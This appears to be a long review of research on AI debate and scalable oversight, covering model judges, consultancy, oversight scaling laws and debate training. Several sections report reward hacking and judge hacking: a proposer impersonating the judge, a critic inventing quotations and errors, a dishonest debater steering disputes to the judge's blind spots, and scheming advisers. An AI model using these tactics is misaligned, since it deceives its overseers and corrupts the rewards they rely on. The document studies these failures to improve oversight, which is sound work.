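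If three judges are each right 88% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is right 96% of the time, which is close to what people achieved. GPT-4-Turbo was right about 79% of the time before voting, and three independent judges at that level would reach 89%. Voting raised it only to about 83%, a smaller gain than people made, so its repeated verdicts must have shared many errors. Part of the human gain may have come from the debates themselves, since each judge read a new transcript and a debater's bad choice of quote in one didn't affect the others. The experiment couldn't separate the effect of new transcripts from the effect of using different judges.

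GPT-3.5-Turbo became a less accurate judge when Khan and colleagues trained it to imitate the New York judges' reasoning. When they trained it on correct answers alone, it matched Claude 2.1, a stronger model. The researchers suspected that models deliberate poorly, and that copying human explanations kept this one from learning a way of deliberating that worked for it.

The experiment measured accuracy, not whether the model's verdicts became more like people's. Irving and colleagues' 2018 plan depended on that similarity, because the model was supposed to predict what a person would decide. A developer might train a very accurate judge on correct answers and still learn little from it about which false arguments would persuade a human supervisor. Valentine mentioned one informal check of agreement that isn't in the paper. A GPT-4 judge read the human debates from the New York study, and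 its verdicts matched the human judges' much more often in debate than in consultancy. That is encouraging for debate, but those debaters were writing for people, so the check doesn't show what happens when debaters write for a model.

### Debaters that models rate differently

The tournament with model judges had suggested that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate. The researchers tested this on people with two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with four drafts and GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16, and collected 519 judgements on 32 new questions. People were less accurate with both than they had been with GPT-4 debaters, which is consistent with the tournament results.

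Human judges' results were nearly the same for the two weak debaters, even though the model judges' ratings had put them 139 points apart. Those ratings had put Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo only 62 points apart, so the large difference in human accuracy should have been between the two weak debaters. Khan and colleagues took this as a sign that people and language models differ in what persuades them.

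The trial batches support the same conclusion. People's accuracy in static debates stayed between 86% and 92%, whether the debater was an earlier GPT-4 with no selection of drafts or GPT-4-Turbo choosing among 16. Choosing among drafts clearly improved the model judge's accuracy but had no visible effect of that size on people's, though the batches used different questions, which could hide a small effect. The human evidence that persuasiveness helps therefore rests mostly on GPT-4 models being better debaters than two older models, and it can't show what would happen if developers trained a debater much harder against a model judge.

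## Model judges as stand-ins for people on a wider range of tasks, from mid-2024

Most of the evidence for debate in early 2024 came from a single reading test. In July 2024 Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran debates on nine sets of questions that covered science, mathematics, logic and images as well as reading. All of their judges were language models. Debate beat consultancy throughout. It also beat direct answering when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but otherwise brought a small gain or none.

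### Why the judges were models

Kenton and colleagues called their judges "stand-ins for human judges". The sandwiching study by Bowman and colleagues had already replaced the experts with an answer key. Kenton and colleagues also replaced the non-experts with language models, "to reduce cost and enable faster iteration speed".

Using model judges saved a lot of human labor. Khan and colleagues had paid for more than a thousand hours of human judging, while Kenton and colleagues made about five million model calls. Many of those calls were for writing or selecting arguments rather than judging. Model judges also let the team put the same questions to every judge in every format and rerun the experiment whenever it changed a setting.

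In the online discussion of the paper, a member of the team said that they still imagined human judges taking part when developers align a model in practice. The team would want much more validation before letting models judge in that setting, and it was training its model judges to be better proxies for people. It used model judges to speed up the research and did not claim that they judged as people do.

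### Nine tasks

Each task supplied 128 questions with one right and one wrong answer.

| Group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Debaters can read a text that the judge can't | QuALITY (stories), BoolQ (yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles), GPQA with an expert's explanation of the answer |
| Everyone sees the same question | MMLU (exam questions), GPQA (hard science questions), GSM8K (school mathematics), PrOntoQA (logic puzzles), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) |
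| Everyone sees the same question and image | MMMU (college-level questions) |

GPQA is in the table twice so that the researchers could compare the same kind of question with and without a hidden text. Only the version with the hidden text gives the debaters an information advantage.

The debaters and consultants were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, the weaker Gemini 1.0 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the image questions. Debates lasted three rounds, both sides wrote at the same time, and each debater chose the best of four drafts.

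### Where debate helped

The table shows how each judge's accuracy after a debate compared with its accuracy when it answered alone.

| Judge | Hidden text | No hidden text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

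When the text was hidden from them, three of the four judges did better after a debate than alone, as in the study by Khan and colleagues. But all four did best when they read the whole text themselves, including Gemma 7B, which gained nothing from debates about a text.

On the questions without a hidden text, Kenton and colleagues gave most weight to two of the four judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They thought that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so there was no gap in ability for debate to close. GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro may not have gained at all. The GPT-3.5 gain could also be due to chance, because four independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 19% of the time even if debate made no difference.

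Debate's advantage over consultancy was much more consistent. The researchers called it significant in their main text, but in an appendix they made an exception for image questions, where they had only one task.

The science magazine *Quanta* reported in *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that on every task and set-up "debate always led to more accuracy", which is true only when debate is compared with consultancy. Zachary Kenton told the magazine that he expected debate to beat the simple baselines on most tasks, because a judge who hears both sides should be better informed. He thought it might not on some tasks, because language models react to irrelevant features, such as which debater spoke last.

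### What the model judges ignored

Because model judges were cheap, Kenton and colleagues could change one feature of the debates at a time. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one, giving the judge up to six worked examples, and having the debaters take turns each made no significant difference. Asking the judge to reason before answering either made no difference or made its judgments worse. The researchers suspected that a weak judge's own reasoning led it to disregard the debaters' better reasoning.

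Choosing the best of four drafts seemed to make Gemini 1.5 Pro more persuasive, but it didn't make the judge significantly more accurate. Khan and colleagues had linked persuasiveness to accuracy, but only on QuALITY. Kenton and colleagues tested the link on a wider range of tasks, using five debaters of different strength in 512 pairings. Each pairing was a single round of opening arguments, judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro. The debater with the right answer had an advantage at every level of skill. On tasks with a text hidden from the judge, stronger debaters made the judge somewhat more accurate. On tasks without one, the debaters differed little in persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy hardly changed. Kenton and colleagues concluded that Khan and colleagues' result might not carry over well to tasks other than QuALITY.

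The persuasiveness ratings may also contain a bias that a human judge would not share. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general ability suggested. Kenton and colleagues speculated that a model judge prefers text from its own model family.

The researchers also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Twelve came from PrOntoQA, which gives a list of statements such as "Fae is a cat" and asks what follows from them. They made the wrong answers by swapping "is" and "is not" in the correct reasoning. In 11 of the 12 debates the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw. By contrast, Khan and colleagues had found that human judges' mistakes mostly came from debates in which the honest side had chosen poor quotes. A careful person might well have noticed a missing "not" once a debater pointed it out, but nobody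 showed these debates to people.

The other 12 debates came from TruthfulQA. In six of them the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by interpreting it in a way that suited its answer. Human judges had trouble with the same tactic in OpenAI's 2019 experiments, so people and models may share this weakness.

### Letting the adviser choose its side

In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed letting the adviser in a consultancy choose its own answer, even if the adviser might be scheming (pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate). Roger argued that this could work if developers trained the adviser to give the most convincing answers and justifications it could.

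Kenton and colleagues tested this version and added a matching one for debate. In open debate, one debater, the protagonist, argues for the answer it prefers, and its opponent must argue for the other. These versions are a fairer test because they are closer to normal use. They also show what happens when the model's preferred answer is wrong, which is when a supervisor is most needed.

The researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, then looked at the existing consultancies in which it had happened to argue for the answer it gave. In the existing debates, they labelled the debater with that answer the protagonist. The model's direct answers were correct for 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images.

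In open consultancy, judges followed the adviser about as often when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one, so their accuracy was high when the adviser was right and low when it was wrong. Judges in open debate rejected wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected more of the right ones.

The effect of that trade-off on average accuracy depends on how often the adviser is right. If it is right on a share r of the questions, the judge accepts right choices at rate a and rejects wrong choices at rate d, then:

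judge accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × d

When r is 88%, a judge that accepts one percentage point fewer of the right choices must reject about seven points more of the wrong ones to keep the same accuracy. For example, a judge that accepts 95% of right choices and rejects 20% of wrong ones is 86% accurate. A judge that accepts 85% of right choices and rejects 60% of wrong ones is only 82% accurate, though it lets through half as many errors. These rates are invented, but the pattern matches the results with a hidden text, where judges were more accurate in open consultancy and better at catching errors in open debate. Without a hidden text, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both, while weaker judges were more accurate in open consultancy.

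Because judges caught more errors in open debate, Kenton and colleagues thought that training with it was less likely to amplify a model's mistakes. Their data also suggest that assigned consultancy understates the risk of an adviser misleading the judge. Judges did worse when the adviser had chosen a wrong answer itself than when it had been told to defend one, probably because advisers tend to choose wrong answers on harder questions.

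Commenting on Kenton and colleagues' post announcing the paper, Roger pointed out that the experiment didn't address what an adviser would do if trained to be as convincing as possible. Such an adviser might do best by arguing for an answer it believed to be false. Roger had originally proposed training the adviser against a judge and then trusting its answers, whereas Kenton and colleagues had a weak judge decide every question. The team replied that open debate's lower accuracy was a somewhat bad sign, and that they hadn't tried a fully open version in which both debaters could pick the same answer.

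### How much the stand-ins had shown

Kenton and colleagues said the evidence for debate would have been strong if judges had clearly scored higher with debate than when answering directly, or if debate had helped them score as well on hidden-text questions as they did when they could read the text. They found neither result, and they gave less weight to debate outperforming consultancy, which they considered a weak baseline.

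They remained optimistic for two reasons. First, the method is meant to include training the debaters on the judge's verdicts, which they hadn't done. Second, they suspected that their judges were unfamiliar with judging debates. Developers tune models heavily to answer questions directly, because users want that and benchmarks test it, and models have much less practice weighing two opposed arguments. Training judges for the task might therefore help. Radhakrishnan's results at Anthropic give this some support, since a judge there gained more from the arguments after training on debates.

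If unfamiliarity explains the weak results without a hidden text, those results reflect how developers train language models and may not apply to people, who learn to judge differently. If the arguments were too hard for a weaker judge to follow, people might do no better. An experiment that uses only model judges can't separate these explanations. Kenton and colleagues listed the absence of people as a limitation and suggested future studies with human judges. They also noted that their debaters' earlier training in honesty might have handicapped the dishonest side.

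### Oversight as the gap grows

With models in both roles, researchers could also ask how oversight changes as the supervised system pulls further ahead of its supervisor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated this as a game between a "Guard", which does the supervising, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. They tried four games:

- In Mafia, a party game, villagers try to identify a hidden killer.
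- In a coding game, the Guard looks for a backdoor that the Houdini has hidden in a program.
- In a simulated AI escape, the Guard tries to keep an AI system contained.
- In debate, the Guard is the judge and the debaters are the Houdinis.

Thirteen models took turns as judge and debater on 20 questions from each of four tests that Kenton and colleagues had also used. Engels and colleagues used the results to give each model separate Elo ratings as a judge and as a debater, which they compared with its general rating on Chatbot Arena.

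They expected a model's skill at any game to change with its general ability in three stages. Below some level of ability, a model can't play at all, so its rating stays flat. Above that level, its rating rises with ability until it plays as well as the game allows, and then levels off. On a simple counting game with a known winning strategy, the models roughly fitted this pattern.

On three of the four debate tests, a model's rating as a judge rose with its general ability, while its rating as a debater stayed about the same. On the fourth, BoolQ, neither rating changed much. Engels and colleagues found this promising, because it suggests that a good enough judge could cope with very persuasive debaters. The result is weaker than that of Khan and colleagues, whose judges became more accurate as the debaters improved, because here better debaters neither helped nor harmed the judge.

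The researchers then used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini were 400 points ahead of the Guard in general ability. They allowed oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage must succeed, so two stages that each work 80% of the time succeed together only 64% of the time. With the best number of stages, they estimated these success rates:

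| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden backdoors | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest figure, but a judge who flips a coin is right 50% of the time, whereas a Guard playing at random would almost never win the other games. At a 400-point gap, the estimate for debate is only 1.7 percentage points better than guessing. The models tested differed by at most 274 points, with Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, so the estimate assumes that the fitted lines continue beyond the data.

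No person judged a debate in this study. It used people's votes only through the Arena ratings, which the researchers treated as an imperfect measure of general ability. A human supervisor has no such rating, so a developer can't use the curves to work out how much more capable than a person the debaters could be before the person's verdicts became no better than chance.

### A score for honesty

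*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates the weakness of judge accuracy as a measure with an imaginary method called OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose answers to school mathematics problems, it argued for the correct one more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score very well without any supervision.

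They proposed measuring how much an AI gains by arguing for the truth. The experimenter has it argue for the right answer, then separately for the wrong one, and records how strongly the judge believes it each time:

agent score difference = log(belief in the right answer when the AI argues for it) − log(belief in the wrong answer when the AI argues for it)

If the judge gives the honest AI a probability of 0.8 and the lying one 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities is about 0.29. A judge who always believes the AI produces a difference of zero, so OpenTrust gets no credit. The measure doesn't require assuming how often an adviser would lie.

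Sudhir and colleagues tested it on 100 school mathematics problems. The debaters were two Claude models, with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3. The judge was always GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with no calculator. For the reported scores, they replaced the logarithms with a related rule that avoids infinite values and gives a perfect debate a score of 2.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
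| Judge answers alone | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate scored highest, but by a small margin. For a judge answering alone, and for debates in which both sides write at once, a score of s means that the judge assigned the right answer an average probability of (s + 2) ÷ 4. This average was about 81% for the judge alone and 85% or 86% with debate.

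The judge did far worse with consultancy than with no advice. Sudhir and colleagues attributed this to the conversation between judge and consultant, because the judge was much harder to mislead when it read one argument and asked no questions. The prompts may account for part of the gap, since they told consultants that their sole goal was to convince the judge, whether or not the answer was correct, and gave the other speakers somewhat different instructions.

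In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, people did much better with consultancy than without help. Those advisers had a story to quote from, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, it would be risky to conclude from GPT-4o-mini that asking questions makes people easier to deceive. Sudhir and colleagues limited the finding to "at least" that judge, had no human judges, and described their experiment as a small demonstration of the method. The experiment also relies on models lying convincingly when prompted to.

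### Debate against collaboration

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) compared debate with a method that borrows from human mediation, in which two AI advisers work together. When the advisers disagree, they look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. After each exchange, each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree, or after five turns, and the judge then gives a verdict.

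Jiang and colleagues used 620 difficult questions from three tests: GPQA, SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level subjects, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. They kept only questions on which two strong models had given different answers and exactly one was right. In the debates, each model defended its own original answer, so neither had to argue for something it had rejected. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, another small Google model. This is the judges' average accuracy with each pair of advisers:

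| What the judge had | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Separate arguments from each adviser | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |

A judge who picked one of the two advisers' answers at random would score 50%, so the debates barely helped these judges. They did better with arguments the advisers wrote without seeing each other's. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, test and adviser pair. When the researchers rebalanced the questions so that each adviser was right about half the time, it won in 11 of 12, so its lead wasn't just due to one adviser being right more often.

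However, its success is weak evidence about the judges. The advisers failed to agree in only 12 cases, and when they did agree, GPT-4o-mini adopted their answer in 605 of 607. The result therefore depended almost entirely on whether the advisers agreed on the correct answer. Always taking the stronger adviser's first answer, without a judge, would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than disagreement resolution.

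Jiang and colleagues regard this insensitivity to the judge as a strength, which it could be if the advisers are reliable. They assume that the advisers follow instructions and reason honestly, and say that both methods are vulnerable if a model is fundamentally dishonest. But debate's proponents designed it partly for systems that supervisors can't trust, and if two advisers agree on a false answer, neither will expose it to the judge. Jiang and colleagues call such cases "agreement traps" and warn that they could lead people to rely too much on automated conclusions.

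The results also depended on how able the judge was. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but debate was ahead by about 3 points for stronger judges, including GPT-4. This is consistent with Irving and Askell's suggestion that debate works only for judges above some threshold. Jiang and colleagues define the judge as a person or a trusted model, but they used only models, so they didn't find out whether people are above that threshold.

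## Model judges as the source of training rewards, 2024–2026

Most of the debaters described so far came from existing models, and the judge's verdicts were used only to score experiments. The 2018 proposal was a training method in which debaters learn from each verdict what wins. Radhakrishnan tried this at Anthropic in 2023, and from 2024 several other groups did so with a language model as the judge. They found that training can produce more accurate verdicts but can also teach debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes.

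In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used model judges as stand-ins for people, to learn what might happen with human judges. When a developer instead trains a system on a model's verdicts, that model is the overseer, whether or not a person would have decided the same way. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026 by Kenton and others at Google DeepMind, suggests that developers could naturally come to use each generation of models to judge the next. Such a judge needn't resemble a person, but it has to remain accurate while training rewards a stronger model for anything the judge favors.

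### One training step

In the Google DeepMind experiment, one model plays two roles. As the proposer it solves a mathematics problem, and as the critic it argues that the solution is wrong. A training step goes like this:

1. The proposer reasons in private and then writes a solution ending in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, but not the private reasoning, and writes a short critique.
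3. The judge, a smaller model, reads all three texts and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The proposer's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight favour the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A critic that exceeds its word limit loses part of its reward.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write text that earned a high reward. The judge stays the same.

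The program picks one turn and has the model write several versions of it to find out which text earned the reward. Suppose the model writes four critiques of the same solution, and the proposer then wins 7, 6, 6 and 1 of the eight votes. The critiques receive rewards of 0.125, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.875, so the model becomes more likely to write critiques like the fourth. This happens even if the solution was correct and the fourth critique therefore misled the judge.

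This calculation doesn't use the correct answer. The researchers had it but used it only to measure the results, because a developer who knew the answers could reward the model for matching them and wouldn't need a judge. Averaging eight verdicts reduces the effect of the judge's random mistakes but not of its consistent ones.

### Self-play with a judge trained on human verdicts

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael of New York University carried out most of the 2023 plan to train debaters using a judge trained on human verdicts.

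The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, trained on the human verdicts from the 2023 study and from Khan and colleagues' study. Before this training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they defended the right answer only half the time. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and they argued for two turns about a story that the judge couldn't read. The judge was generally the more capable model, so the debaters' only advantage was that they could read the story.

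The researchers first trained the debaters to imitate existing debates, then had them debate copies of themselves. Whenever it was one debater's turn, the program sampled two speeches, so a debate with two turns branched into four endings. Each speech scored the judge's average confidence in that debater's answer over the endings that followed it. The training target was the probability that the first speech was better than the second:

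P(first is better) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two speeches' scores. Scores of 0.70 and 0.50 give a target of about 80%, while scores of 0.52 and 0.50 give about 53%. The standard method, direct preference optimization, would treat both pairs as clear wins for the first speech. With the new version, the model learns little from near-ties.

After training, the debaters won 82.5% of their debates against the version trained only by imitation. The judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by 4 percentage points, or about 17 more correct answers. The researchers trained consultants in a similar way. The judge accepted the consultants' answers 36% of the time before this training and about half the time after it, but became no more accurate. The table gives the judge's accuracy, averaged over the versions of the model saved during training.

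| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, one for each answer, judged separately | 72% |
| The same two consultants, judged together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Debate scored nine points higher than a single consultant, and seven of those points came from the judge hearing a case for each answer. Letting the speakers reply to each other added at most two points, and one-turn debates with no replies did as well as two-turn debates. The researchers found little evidence that the judge benefited from one side exposing the other's errors.

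After training, debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story, so they seem to have won partly by giving the judge more evidence. Trained consultants quoted less, although this varied a lot. The researchers also had GPT-4o judge the same speeches without training it first. The debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that the debaters had not just learned the quirks of one judge, though both judges are OpenAI models and may share weaknesses.

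Human verdicts shaped this judge, so it came closer than most model judges to the 2018 idea of a model that predicts what people would decide. The researchers measured accuracy with the reading test's answer key. But no people judged the trained debaters, so the experiment lacked the human checks in the 2023 plan.

### When a critic gives a weaker judge better labels

Elasky and colleagues (May 2026) tested debate without hidden texts, in which the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer but is a weaker model than the debaters. They did not train any debaters, but measured how often the judge's verdict would have been the right reward.

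The proposer wrote and defended its own answer, and the critic could agree or disagree with it. For comparison, the proposer also presented its case to the judge without a critic, a setup called open consultancy. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Test programs or hidden solutions determined which answers were correct, so no people served as judges.

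The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1 because a judge that accepts every answer can still have high accuracy. For one class of answers, F1 is 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number the judge correctly puts in the class, FP the number it wrongly puts there and FN the number it misses. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. If 70 of 100 answers are correct and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

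| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
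| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The size of the gain depends on the prompt. With a simpler prompt, the first pair gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

The critic helped only when it was better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than the judge was after reading the answer alone, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Being better at solving problems wasn't enough. In the second and third pairs, the critic was the better solver but only about as good as the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge checked answers much less often once it had a critique to read.

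Where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct answers it rejected hardly changed. Accepting fewer wrong answers is the more useful improvement for training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the error, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

Elasky and colleagues called their explanation a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in the other two, so the data can't show whether one matters without the other. A June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added mathematics problems and described the result as an ability threshold that the judge must reach, like the one Irving and Askell had suspected for people. The researchers also suggested that developers check beforehand whether the critic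 beats the judge. That check needs questions with known answers, which developers lack for the tasks where they most need help with supervision.

### Judge hacking

Judge hacking happens when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors or biases instead of by being right. Carro and colleagues use the term for exploiting people's biases, but it applies equally to a model's. They also summarise a theoretical argument from *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win.

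In a recursive debate, the debaters keep narrowing their dispute until the judge has only one small question to decide. Suppose a dispute could end at any of 1,000 small questions and the judge gets 990 of them right. If the final question were chosen at random, the judge would be wrong 1% of the time. But the debaters influence where the dispute ends. A dishonest debater that can steer it to one of the ten questions the judge always gets wrong will win despite the judge's 99% average accuracy, even if its opponent knows the truth and says so.

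According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and co-authors consider it crucial for judges to be reliable on every claim a dishonest debater can reach, not just on average. The 2018 complexity argument assumed such a judge. Random errors are less of a threat, because a developer can ask the judge the same question several times. Catching systematic errors would take a second judge with different weaknesses, which is why Voudouris and co-authors propose diverse juries.

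Replacing the model judge with a human wouldn't remove the problem. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) identifies systematic human error as a weakness of debate and discusses protocol changes that might reduce its effect.

### Debate training on mathematics

By 2026, two groups had trained debaters on mathematics problems and seen judge hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, as both proposer and critic on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The proposer's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

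A proposer can keep improving even when the judge's verdicts are unreliable, because training depends on differences in reward. Suppose the critic's objections lead the judge to accept only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still earn three times as much reward as wrong ones on average, so the proposer keeps learning to solve problems. But the judge rejects most correct solutions, so its verdicts would be a poor guide to which solutions a person should trust.

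The Google DeepMind researchers thought Wells and colleagues had limited the model's private reasoning because it could already solve most of the MATH problems. The Google DeepMind experiment used harder problems, similar to those in a selective American school competition. The proposer and critic were a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems, slightly more than the proposer at the start of training, but the proposer soon overtook it. The table shows the proposer's best accuracy on problems it hadn't trained on.

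| Source of the reward | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reads only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| A program checks the final answer | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the ordinary judge and the answer checker ((74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6)). The researchers cared more that accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic, whereas without one it fell while the proposer's reward kept rising. A developer without correct answers to check against can't tell when accuracy peaks, so training that stays near the peak is worth more than the extra two points.

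To track the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong ones it rejects, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. These hypothetical figures show a judge before and after a proposer learns to exploit it. The proposer gets 70 of its 100 solutions right both times.

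| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| After | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 0.20 |

The proposer is no better at mathematics, but its reward has risen by a third. A developer who saw only the reward would think training was going well.

In the real experiment, MCC fell steadily without a critic and held up much longer with one. Without a critic, the proposer learned to include text that impersonated the judge or another participant. This text appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer didn't learn to impersonate others, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

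The critic was not especially honest. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended only on the proposer losing. By the end of training, it rarely conceded, whichever prompt it had. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning and also quibbled about the wording of problems, though the quibbles seldom won a majority of votes.

The comparison pools only three training runs without a critic and four with one, and the answer checker had a single run. The researchers acknowledged that their statistics treat related attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. They cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer, so some of the delay in judge hacking may come from slower training. Accuracy with a critic levelled off about 40% of the way through training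 and then held steady, which suggests that slower training isn't the whole explanation.

A program checked the final answers, and the researchers examined the models' behaviour with partly automated methods. The experiment had no human judges, so it can't show whether the tricks that fooled Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite would also have fooled people.

### Whether the critic has to learn

Debate's proponents expect a proposer to stay honest if its opponent improves along with it. Preliminary tests at Google DeepMind support this, since critics that didn't learn during training did no better than having no critic. By contrast, in *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues found that optimising the proposer against a fixed critic worked about as well as optimising both. They used best-of-N sampling as a low-compute substitute for training, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and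 GPT-5.4-mini as debaters, weaker open models as judges, and problems in programming, logic and formal mathematics.

Different methods may explain the disagreement, because only training can teach a critic arguments it wouldn't already have written. The question matters a lot in practice, because if a fixed critic is enough, developers can avoid training a model to attack correct answers.

Gould and colleagues also found that more rounds of debate reduced judge hacking where it occurred. In experiments at Google DeepMind, letting the proposer reply made no difference with the normal judge, but it helped when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. The critic learned to bluff the weakened judge by inventing quotations and errors, and the judge often believed it. When the proposer could reply, its accuracy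 came close to the level reached with the normal judge and a single critique. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from replies, but they tested existing models, which had not learned to bluff a particular judge.

An experiment with image classifiers in place of language models suggests that a critic might also help by making the judge harder to exploit. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a fixed judge became less accurate as a consultant grew more capable, but its accuracy held steady in debate. Debate barely beat averaging the same judge's verdicts over random parts of the image, however, so the opponent seems not to have exposed many lies. When the researchers kept retraining the judge on the debaters' and consultants' latest behaviour, debate was only about as good as consultancy. Language-model developers could also retrain their judges, but they would need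 reliable verdicts to train them on.

### What a judge's flaws do to the reward

Model judges' preference for longer answers was well known by 2024. In preliminary runs at Google DeepMind without a word limit, the critic made much longer arguments and soon won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

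Two remedies without a critic both did worse than the ordinary judge. In one, the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, much as people give feedback in RLHF. The proposer learned to exploit the judge faster, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. In the other, the proposer had to write its solution in short numbered steps. This lowered its best accuracy, and its performance then fell quickly.

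A flaw in the judge is also easier to learn than the task. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the problems, a model rewarded by the answer checker did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised. A model rewarded by the judge showed a much smaller gap in reward, even while it was hacking the judge. Their explanation is that mathematical skills apply to particular problems, while the same trick may fool the judge on all of them. A model could therefore learn a trick from only a few problems on which it works.

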